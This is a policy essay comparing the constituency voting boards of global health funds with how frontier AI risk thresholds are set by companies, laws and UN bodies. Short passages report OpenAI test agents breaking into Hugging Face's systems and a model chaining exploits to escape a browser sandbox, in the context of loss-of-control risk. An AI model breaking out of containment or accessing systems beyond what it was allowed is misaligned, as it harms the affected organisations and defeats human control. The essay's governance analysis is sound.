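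A much larger study, *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (Witter, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), came out of the Future of Global Health Initiatives, a review that ran from 2022 to 2023. It drew on 271 documents and 335 participants in 66 countries, though some people may have been counted twice. Participants regarded funders as the most powerful group because only funders can withdraw the money. They doubted that board membership gave recipient governments much power, since these governments lacked information and the boards met rarely. Several said it was impossible to "speak out" at meetings, and some thought certain large NGOs had more power than the countries receiving the grants.

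The researchers held 76 interviews at global level, including 18 with people from the health initiatives and 15 with donor governments, but none with the recipient governments whose influence is in question. The 57 government participants took part mainly through country interviews and regional consultations, where they presumably talked more about grants at home than about the global boards. Lambin and colleagues had no category for board members from implementing countries either. Both studies therefore mostly report what other people think of these countries' influence. Ministers who have won concessions in committee might report more influence, though they might also exaggerate it.

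Witter and colleagues also heard that some boards were "engineered for stasis", because balancing so many constituencies slows decisions. A working veto would look the same to anyone who wanted reform. But the researchers attribute much of the problem to donors' failure to coordinate and to campaign groups that lobby for a single disease. About half of the Global Fund's budget goes to HIV, for example, and one person they interviewed thought that tuberculosis deserved more than HIV. South East Asia, with nearly half of the world's tuberculosis burden, would gain from such a shift, while African countries with severe HIV epidemics would lose. The dispute divides implementing countries, so the unchanged split is not evidence that donors overruled them.

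According to Bruen and colleagues, Garrett Wallace Brown and Barnes argued in 2011 that the Global Fund puts its accountability to donors above its accountability to the other partners on its board. Brown later led the research behind the call for a third African seat. The 2011 argument explains why the board might defer to donors, but showing that it does requires evidence from its actual decisions.

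### The vote the United States lost

The Global Fund keeps some money, which it calls catalytic investment, back from country grants. This money pays for work that crosses borders or that national programmes tend to neglect, such as introducing new drugs, running regional programmes and removing legal barriers to care. In February 2026 the board approved the priorities for this money by 19 votes to one, with the United States voting against.

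The likely reason is that the money also pays for advocacy on behalf of groups such as sex workers, which the American administration dislikes. Djoko Kamgain gives this explanation in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* and attributes the account of the vote to anonymous sources. The Global Fund confirms the vote but gives no reason for it.

The fund's largest donor lost this vote to everyone else, so the result doesn't show implementing countries defeating donors as a group. The other nine members of the donor group voted with the seven implementing regions, and several of them had argued for catalytic investment at least as warmly as the regions had. Germany wrote that it had consistently supported such investment, even when money was short. Japan called it indispensable for bringing the fund's services into ordinary health care.

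The United States also gave up rather little. The motion covered priorities, some of which had no funding yet. A second motion released $260 million for catalytic work, and all twenty members, including the United States, voted for it. That motion also released $10.78 billion for country grants, so the United States could not have voted against the catalytic money without also voting against the grants.

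### What the African members asked for

The proposal received 19 votes in favour, but the two African constituencies qualified their support. In a joint statement, they said that catalytic money should be a proportion of the fund's resources rather than a fixed sum, and that they were "firmly opposed" to any increase at the expense of country grants.

The board approved a fixed $260 million in catalytic money. According to France's statement, the secretariat had proposed keeping that amount even though the total available would be less than $12.26 billion. The total came to $10.78 billion, so a proportional cut would have left about $229 million in catalytic money and moved the other $31 million to country grants, raising them by 0.3 per cent. The African members' yes votes are understandable given how little was at stake, but they did not get the text they had asked for.

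Both African constituencies also wanted the fund to support manufacturing in Africa. France and Germany wanted the same, but the request made little visible progress. Germany noted that the plan set aside only $10 million for regional manufacturing, compared with $115 million for new products, most of which come from outside Africa. The official report records a general welcome for regional manufacturing but no amendment to raise the amount.

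The clearest example of implementing countries failing to change a text is still the strategy framework, which the board adopted in July 2021 although both African members voted against it. Some of the wording may have been changed in their favor before the vote, but they evidently thought the changes were not enough.

African governments did better in an argument with civil society over direct funding for community groups. At the February 2026 meeting, the communities' delegation and the NGOs from developed countries again asked for ways to provide it, but the idea did not become a motion. The secretariat replied that direct funding could discourage governments from paying for such groups themselves, and that working outside the national coordinating committees risked a "backlash". The African constituencies had insisted in writing that those committees remain the highest authority over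 grants in each country.

The proposal appears to have stalled because staff expected governments to resist it. That is consistent with governments having influence without a vote, but the evidence is circumstantial. The secretariat may have sincerely believed its argument about discouraging governments, and donors may also have had doubts.

### Cuts and deadlines without a vote

In 2025 the Global Fund cut $1.4 billion from countries' existing budgets, roughly a tenth of the total. The Executive Director told the board that abrupt changes in funding since February had made the cuts necessary. Inspectors visited five countries and were comfortable with how the fund had managed the cuts, although people there were frustrated by the short deadlines.

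The official account does not identify which board members supported or opposed particular cuts, so it is impossible to tell from this episode whether implementing countries influenced how the fund distributed the cuts. Those countries could not influence the shortfall itself. By February 2026, donors had converted 83 per cent of their pledges for that grant cycle into contributions, according to the Eastern Mediterranean constituency.

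The fund has since warned governments, in the letters setting out their funding for 2026 to 2028, that it may take some of the money back if donors do not pay. The African constituencies accepted this but wanted staff to exhaust every alternative first. NGOs from developed countries asked that the board review the guidance on how such reductions would work. The secretariat answered that it would take money back only as a last resort and that procedures for informing the board and its committees already existed.

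An even more consequential decision is when funding will end permanently. The secretariat presented a plan under which up to 80 national programmes, each for one disease in one country, could receive their final grants in this funding cycle or the next. Programmes receiving their final grants in this cycle would have at least four years to prepare, with those grants ending by 2030. Members broadly supported a timetable. The African constituencies want to depend less on donors, but they want each country to define its own path. Other members worried about the pace.

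The secretariat brought this plan to the board "for input" rather than for decision, so there was no motion that a blocking minority could stop. Members could criticise the plan, but staff could choose whether to take the criticism into account.

At the same meeting, however, various constituencies asked for a review of the rules for redirecting money during a grant cycle, because the rules were about ten years old and conditions had changed. The secretariat agreed to work on it with the leaders of the strategy committee before the first such decision in early 2027. The report does not name the constituencies that asked, so this may have been a success for implementing countries, for donors or for both.

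### What a donor can do without voting

The Global Fund created its office of inspector general largely because the United States Congress threatened to withhold funding. According to Bruen and colleagues, Congress authorised withholding 25 per cent of the American contribution until the fund met certain conditions, chiefly the creation of an independent office to scrutinise grants. The board agreed to create one in July 2005, and Congress kept the condition in place for some time afterwards to make sure that the office worked. Anyone who looked only at the board's decision would see members of both voting groups exercising their judgement and miss the pressure from Congress.

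Donors used the same leverage in 2011. They suspended their funding after the inspector general reported losses from grants and the press picked up the story. The Global Fund then overhauled its financial controls. The donors had a reasonable case, since an independent panel found at least one financial management problem in almost every grant. Recipients may also have benefited from some of the reforms.

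A donor can also attach conditions to its money. Under George W. Bush, the United States refused to pay for generic HIV medicines until its own drug regulator had cleared them. Some board members thought this slowed decisions and undermined the board's discussions.

Private donors now shape spending by choosing what their gifts are for. In the latest replenishment they committed a record $1.34 billion, including $306 million of the $566 million for catalytic work. Money for country grants is 9.3 per cent below the previous cycle's level after the 2025 cuts, while earmarked and catalytic money is 29.7 per cent above that cycle's original level. The African members could argue against spending pooled money on catalytic work, but they could not redirect private gifts to country grants.

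NGOs from developed countries calculated that, under the catalytic plan, work on governments' financial management received twice its optimal funding, while other work to prepare countries for the end of grants received about 80 per cent of its optimal amount. They complained that a growing share of the money was earmarked, but did not blame any particular donor.

Donors do not always get their way, partly because they have disagreed with each other about which treatments to fund and how to deliver them. Bruen and colleagues report that the Global Fund's panel of technical experts supported AIDS treatment when some donors resisted it. This was an important defeat for those donors, but it seems to have resulted more from the experts' independence than from implementing countries' votes.

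Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting*, an editorial on the February meeting, is more pessimistic. It argues that the United States now demands more openly that the fund follow American domestic priorities, and that advocacy and rights work are therefore easily pushed aside. The 19 to one vote counts against this argument. It would count less if staff began to leave such work out of their proposals to avoid provoking the largest donor, because a vote would not reveal that.

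### Corridors, drafts and the Gates Foundation

In a study by Witter and colleagues, one participant said they had stopped going to meetings because everything turned into "politics and corridor speak". Donors, international agencies and the funds' staff can talk informally all year in Geneva and Washington, while most representatives of implementing countries have to fly in. The African Constituency Bureau is also based elsewhere, in Addis Ababa.

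Several participants also noticed that poorer countries sent ministers while donors sent officials from aid agencies. They thought this mismatch made it harder for the ministers to contribute. At the Global Fund, ministers now hold only some of the regional seats.

The secretariat has an advantage over everyone on the board. Witter and colleagues found that its senior leaders had considerable influence because the board met for only a few hours every six months, which is too little for proper oversight. Below them, the managers who handle grants to particular countries had more power than the technical advisers. People who dealt with these managers thought the managers' main incentive was to pay the money out.

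Timing adds to this advantage. In February 2026 members received the final figures for the money available the day before they discussed them, which is too little time for a member who represents twenty governments to consult those governments. However, the change in the figures was within the 10 per cent margin that the audit and finance committee had allowed, and nobody voted against it.

Countries can be excluded entirely from drafting a proposal that affects them. Bruen and colleagues report that critics of an earlier proposal for tiered pricing, in which the price of a medicine depends on a country's income, complained that its backers had apparently developed it without many of the low- and middle-income governments it would affect. By the time such a proposal reaches a board, members are mostly debating an idea that others developed.

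The Gates Foundation has several of these kinds of influence. It holds a permanent seat at Gavi, and it chaired the investors' group of the Global Financing Facility alone until 2019. According to Witter and colleagues, it also supports bodies that coordinate the work of the different health agencies. It can therefore shape an idea at several stages before any board votes on it.

Lambin and colleagues go further and say that the foundation drives leading strategic decisions at the Global Fund, where the private foundations share a single vote. They draw this from earlier literature and do not trace any decision that the foundation won against opposition. The claim is plausible for Gavi, because the foundation helped create and fund it. The claim needs more evidence than Lambin and colleagues give for the Global Fund, where governments supply nearly all the money.

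### Money for the member's own country

Researchers could partly test whether a board seat carries influence by checking whether a country receives more money while one of its officials holds the seat than before or afterwards. This would be better than comparing members with non-members, because regions may choose members from countries with large programmes or capable ministries, and those countries would attract more money anyway.

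Any effect of a board seat on a country's funding would be hard to detect at the Global Fund, because it could easily be too small to stand out among so many countries. The Fund divides most of its money by a formula, and staff then adjust the results. In 2026 they tried to limit the cuts for the poorest and most fragile countries, and moved about 1 per cent of the money to the worst gaps in malaria work (the board had allowed up to 2 per cent). One per cent is about $108 million, roughly what an average country receives over the three-year funding period.

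There would also be few cases to study, since seven regional seats with two-year terms produce 35 terms in a decade. Some of those terms go to consultants or NGO staff who may not particularly want to help their own governments. Terms also do not align with grant cycles, so an official may leave before the decisions they influenced take effect.

Even a positive result would be ambiguous. It would show that a seat benefits the country that holds it, but that country is supposed to speak for about twenty others. If Kenya's grants grew during a Kenyan member's term and Burundi's did not, the constituency system would have given one state influence at the expense of its neighbours. Comparing whole regions before and after a change in their number of seats would be a better test, but the number of regional seats has not changed recently enough to allow it.

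### The best case on each side

The best argument that the seats matter is that donors at the Global Fund need implementers' support. Every contested motion needs seven votes from the implementer group, so anyone who drafts one has to consider what at least some of the regions will accept. The secretariat's caution over direct grants to community groups is consistent with this, as is the frustration of reformers who find the board slow. On this view, donors are rarely defeated openly because people avoid bringing motions they expect to lose, and the seats influence decisions mostly before the board meets.

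That argument is fairly convincing for stopping proposals but somewhat less so for changing texts, because it is hard to tell a proposal that staff softened in advance from one they never meant to be harsh. A weakness of the argument is that it can explain almost any record, since it credits the regions with shaping motions that pass unanimously and with blocking those that fail. The African vote against the strategy framework is useful because it fits neither case. Two members objected for 18 months, and the drafters decided they could proceed without their support.

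The best argument on the other side is that donors settle the most important questions outside the boards. They decide how much money there is, and their failure to pay led to the cuts of 2025. Congress got its inspector general by threatening to withhold money. The United States obtained a commitment on vaccines from Gavi while it had no seat there, whereas African governments, which have two seats at the Global Fund, could not get a proposal for a third onto the board's agenda. The plan to end grants for up to 80 programmes came to the board, but the board did not vote on it. These cases suggest that seats do not explain much about which states get what they want.

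Implementing countries did not prevail over most of the donors on something the donors cared about in any of these decisions. The vote on catalytic investment comes closest, but nine of the ten donor-group members sided with the regions. The seats have a little more effect on the agenda, because members can get a subject discussed and sometimes reviewed. The case of the third African seat suggests that this influence is limited when donors and civil society are unenthusiastic.

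The boards decide more than money, so an argument against the implementing countries' seats that considers only money goes too far. A donor can refuse to pay, but it cannot change the Global Fund's rules on voting or grant eligibility unless enough implementing members agree. The seats are most likely to give countries influence over decisions like these, which need the board's consent. They give the least influence where a donor can act alone, or where staff need only consult the board before going ahead.

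## Who sets AI risk thresholds now and which states take part

Companies write most of the risk thresholds for frontier AI, and a few governments have added legal duties. Hardly any decision about acceptable risk needs the agreement of a state other than the developer's own, whereas a change to the Global Fund's rules needs votes from implementing countries. States without frontier AI do have places on several international bodies that study and discuss the risk.

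### Companies that write and apply their own thresholds

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". The current wording for cyberattacks, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), puts a model at this level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. A model also qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

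On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet this definition. In one test the model had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions to only a small group of testers at first. The threshold slowed the company down, but OpenAI had written it, decided that Astra met it, and concluded that its own safeguards reduced the danger enough for release.

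Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also consults outside experts but does not make a release depend on any government's agreement. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Presumably the same people will approve the new wording.

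Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines its thresholds in similar terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers the automation of AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

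Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and at least three of them changed how it defines or measures a threshold. Frequent revision is sensible when the evidence changes this fast, but it would make it hard for governments to comment, because a group of twenty countries would struggle to agree on a response to one version before the next came out.

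The 2026 rewrite also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to do. The company had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

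This argument is reasonable for one company in a race. It also implies that no developer can decide by itself how much risk the world will bear, which is a good reason to give someone else authority over all of them. Anthropic accepts this and thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety, with countries harmonising their rules. It does not specify which countries would choose those third parties.

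### What the laws leave to the companies

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The amount of computing is easy to measure, but crossing the threshold does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

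The European Parliament and the Council, in which the 27 member governments vote, adopted the Act in 2024. Most of those governments, including Latvia's and Portugal's, have no frontier developer at home, but they had a vote on a legal threshold for models that American companies build. This is probably the clearest case of states without frontier developers sharing authority over frontier AI. They have that authority because they belong to a union that makes law for one of the world's largest markets. Kenya had no vote, though people there use many of the same models.

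The European Commission relied on a code of practice for the details. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. But the code asks each signatory to define its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, and kept its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

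The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, works mainly by requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to an analysis for the Legislature. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to another.

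State legislators and the governor decided all this. The bill drew on the work of experts the governor had convened, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Lobbying by the technology industry then weakened it, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. As of November 2026, nothing in California set a substantive standard for a model to meet before release, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

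| Threshold | Who decided | Who else had input | What follows when a model or risk crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Company leadership | Internal advisers, outside experts | Stronger safeguards before further development or release |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Company board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's planned safeguards, and recommendations to the industry |
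| EU's 10²⁵ operations | European Parliament and 27 governments | Developers, academics and civil society, on the code of practice | Duties to assess, reduce and report risks |
| California's 50 people or $1 billion | State legislature and governor | Expert group, technology companies | Duty to explain how the developer manages the risk |

Only the company thresholds directly affect whether a model is released, and they are also the ones that no foreign government helps set.

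### Why evidence cannot choose the number

Scientists can try to estimate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, but they cannot work out in the same way how large a chance is acceptable, because that depends on what people would gain from the model, what they fear losing and who would bear the loss.

Nuclear regulators openly choose how much risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British limits, under which a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers can say where a plant falls between those limits, but how much its owner should spend to reduce the risk is partly a political question.

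Suppose that regulators applied the same figures to an AI catastrophe that killed eight million people, about a tenth of one per cent of the world's population:

| Chance per model per year | Expected deaths per model per year | Chance of a catastrophe with ten models over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 8 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The last column assumes that the risks from different models are independent. A limit that sounds strict for one model allows a fairly large total risk once several companies deploy models, so someone also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry.

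An average also hides who is exposed. The United States gets jobs, tax revenue and strategic advantages from its AI companies, and it has a large health system to respond to an epidemic. Burundi gets much less from those companies, and the same epidemic would probably kill a larger share of those infected there. Burundi's government might therefore want a lower risk limit, or it might want a higher one if it expected AI to provide medical advice where there are no doctors. States without frontier AI would not necessarily be the cautious ones, and the only way to know what they would accept is to ask them.

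The threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 changed without any new measurement. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that counted a risk as catastrophic if it threatened more than 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis gives 50. No experiment could have shown that the lower figure was correct, though legislators may have had good reasons for choosing it. The law's other measure, $1 billion in damage, is also a choice made by a rich state, and a much smaller loss would be a national disaster for the smallest economies.

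Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model, because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable. Two years later, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers still express acceptable risk mostly through capabilities. This makes their value judgement about how much risk to accept harder to see. When OpenAI concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an outsider cannot tell whether it has accepted a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

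Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline. They use different baselines, and the choice can decide the result. If the baseline includes competitors' models that are nearly as dangerous, each company can truthfully report that its own model adds little, while the total danger keeps rising. People in countries without frontier AI, such as Malawi, have reason to care about the total.

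### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to set those thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". That wording let each company judge when to involve its home government, and it did not mention the governments of countries without a developer.

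At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a separate government statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The signatories, which included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, aimed, among other things, to identify the point at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without adequate safeguards, with contributions from companies, civil society, academics and the international community. In principle, this gave several states that do not develop frontier AI a part in working out common thresholds.

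The companies' promise led many developers to publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds. The governments' promise has produced much less. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found in January that nobody had published a single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds, and that the international community's input was still needed. The difference is unsurprising, because a company needs only its own board's approval, while the 28 signatories would have had to agree on a subject most of their officials had only just begun to study.

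### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

The UN has given states without frontier AI their most visible places. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members serving three-year terms. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

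More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists proposed members from countries including Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda, and two each from Germany and the United States. Their nationalities are spread far more evenly than those at the companies that set thresholds. But the members serve in a personal capacity, much as Gavi's unaffiliated board members do, so Uganda's government cannot instruct the Ugandan member. Unlike those board members, they do not vote on anything that binds an institution's spending or conduct.

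The negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries asked for a limited channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and for more say over nominations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries firmly opposed any opening for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI, so this is one side's account.

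Both positions make sense, depending on what the Panel is for. Scientists who estimate the chance of a catastrophe should be free to report figures that governments dislike. But if the Panel had to decide what chance is acceptable, its members would need some authority to speak for the people at risk, which forty experts chosen for their knowledge do not have. The UN's climate panel partly separates these jobs, since experts assess the evidence while governments help define the questions and approve the summaries. The AI Panel has no comparable assembly of governments above it. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments on all sides had wanted to keep it independent of the industry.

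The Panel's powers are also narrow. It publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and briefs on particular subjects. It may not deal with military AI. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The Panel published its first brief on 21 September. It examined what had gone wrong when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks, held back a large training run for longer, and then restarted that run on 28 August, more than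 three weeks before the brief came out. Governments learned a good deal from the brief, but it came too late to inform OpenAI's response, and OpenAI would not have had to follow it.

The United States objected even to this weak Panel, calling it and the related Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, and demanded a recorded vote on the members. The UN reported that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Like the Global Fund's 19 to one vote on catalytic investment, this shows that a majority can outvote the United States when it has little at stake. The United States would have more at stake in a vote to limit the AI that American companies may build, and its delegate had already warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" such technologies.

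The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, is open to every UN member as well as to companies, civil society and others. It meets once a year for up to two days, and the first full meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The first two came from El Salvador and Estonia. A small country can therefore influence the agenda, but the participants do not vote on rules.

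A third body, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the earlier AI summits. It is a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN Panel. About thirty governments, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, have each nominated someone to its advisory panel, as have the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The report does not recommend particular policies.

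| Body | Members or participants | Who chooses them | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Publishes assessments |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, civil society and others | Governments send their own delegates | Discusses, and co-chairs write a summary |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Nominees of about 30 governments and three organisations | Each government or organisation | Comments on drafts |

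None of these bodies has the authority to set risk or capability thresholds. The Panel could still affect thresholds indirectly, for example by reporting that developers' tests miss an important danger. A government without its own AI scientists would then have an authoritative source to cite against a company's reassurances. How much this helps depends on whether the company or its home government chooses to listen.

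### Few proposals for shared authority

Researchers have proposed many international institutions for AI but have seldom worked out how states without frontier AI would vote on a risk threshold. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus, another would set international standards and help governments apply them, a third would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would do safety research. The paper compares the third with public-private health partnerships such as Gavi, so the comparison concerns Gavi's work getting a technology to countries that cannot afford it. The paper does not propose Gavi's board as a way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

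*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) came closer to giving these states some leverage. It proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from a country that failed. A state with no AI developers would therefore have some influence as a customer. However, losing a market as small as Burundi's would matter little to a large developer, so among states without developers, the plan favours those that are rich or act together.

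The more recent Global Call for AI Red Lines, which has supporters from around the world, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on risks that nobody may take. They do not seem close to agreement. A red line avoids some of the difficulty of choosing a probability, because it rules out certain uses or behaviour altogether. Someone still has to decide which red lines to set and whether a given model has crossed one, and the campaign does not allot votes on either question.

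Developing countries have asked in general terms for a larger part in AI governance. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that guarantee these countries fair inclusion. China's place in the bloc complicates the request, because China has frontier developers and may not want the same limits as countries without them.

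No prominent proposal uses the constituency boards of the Global Fund or Gavi as its model for setting AI risk thresholds. The nearest official opening is a modest one, the talks that the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, must hold among governments to find "common understandings" on the priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation at the Assembly session that starts that September, where governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. States without frontier AI could use the talks to ask for a role in setting thresholds, but any resulting limit would need the governments of countries where frontier AI is developed to give it legal force.

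## Applying the constituency model to an AI threshold panel

In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards for frontier AI, help verify them and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was signed by the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, but not by those of the United States, China or India. It leaves open who would sit on the institution and how they would vote. The boards of the health funds offer one possible answer, although they do a different job.

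### Handing out money and restraining developers

A fund hands out money that its recipients want, so recipients who block a budget usually hurt themselves first. A threshold panel would restrain developers for the sake of others. If a developer needed the panel's permission, a state that blocked a decision would delay someone else's product and might lose little itself. This makes the model stronger where developers need permission.

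It also makes the panel harder to set up. Donors to the Global Fund let its board allocate their money but, as Ooms and Hammonds point out, still decide how much to give. Developer states would have to let others overrule them on an industry they consider vital to their wealth and security.

The most damaging difference for the constituency model is that other donors can partly replace a donor's money, but nothing can replace a developer state's control of its AI models. When the United States stopped paying Gavi, other governments filled the donor seats and the programme carried on with less money. If the American government ignored a risk limit, American models would be as dangerous as before, even if every other state obeyed it.

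Some states without frontier AI have more to bargain with than aid recipients do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle-power" for a place that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models through its market, regional standing or regulations. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds government purchasing and the trillions of dollars that asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have at stake in frontier AI. These levers strengthen the model for the large or rich states in this group, but they do little for Burundi unless it can act together with others.

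Recipients also know their own programmes, so a health ministry can tell the Global Fund's board from experience that a grant condition will not work in rural clinics. No foreign ministry has similar experience to help it judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and the developer runs most of the tests. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models themselves. In November, nine governments and nine companies agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. That would help, but most states would still be reading the results of tests that others had designed.

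The evidence gap weakens the model less if panel members decide only how much risk to accept and leave scientists to estimate the risk. Malawi's government knows how few intensive-care beds the country has and how much its people might gain from AI medical advice. Both facts are relevant to how much risk it should accept, and a company in California is unlikely to know either.

Implementing countries all want grants, though they disagree about how to divide the money, whereas states without frontier AI disagree about whether they want limits at all. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from September. Barbados wanted rules that every state had a chance to shape. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that slowing it could become "a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria refused to "surrender our technological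 future to paranoia". These states would often vote against one another, which weakens any plan that treats them as a bloc.

In one respect, the constituency model suits an AI threshold panel better than it suits a fund. A fund can send money to one country instead of another, so a minister with a regional seat may be tempted to use it for their own country. A risk threshold applies to everyone, so Kenya's representative could not obtain a safer limit for Kenya than for Burundi.

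### What happens if nothing passes

How much power a veto gives a group of states depends on what happens when the panel reaches no decision, even if each state's voting power and preferences stay the same. Suppose developer states would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per model per year, while the other states want 1 in a million. If no decision means no limit, the developer states can reject every limit stricter than the one they would have chosen anyway. If it means that no new model may be released, they would probably accept something much closer to 1 in a million, because even a strict limit is better for them than a halt.

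The other states could not fully use this advantage, because many of them also want the new models. Nigeria, for example, would lose something from a long halt, and developer states would know that.

The International Whaling Commission, in which member states set limits on hunting whales, has faced this problem for more than forty years. Its binding rules need a three-quarters majority, so until 1982 whaling states could block a ban with just over a quarter of the votes. That year the commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catches at zero from 1986, and promised a review by 1990. Since then, opponents of whaling have needed just over a quarter of the votes to keep the ban. The commission accepted its scientists' procedure for calculating catch limits in 1994, but talks on inspection reached an impasse in 2007, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International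 Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018), so the zero limit has stayed in force.

The same voting rule also blocks opponents of whaling when they want something new. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed in 2018 with 39 votes for and 25 against, as IISD reported. It failed again in 2024 with 40 for and 14 against, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. That was 74 per cent of the votes cast, and it would have passed if one opponent had changed sides. It failed again in 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026). At the same meeting, a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda to open the way to commercial whaling again was withdrawn on the last day, as Kessler (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

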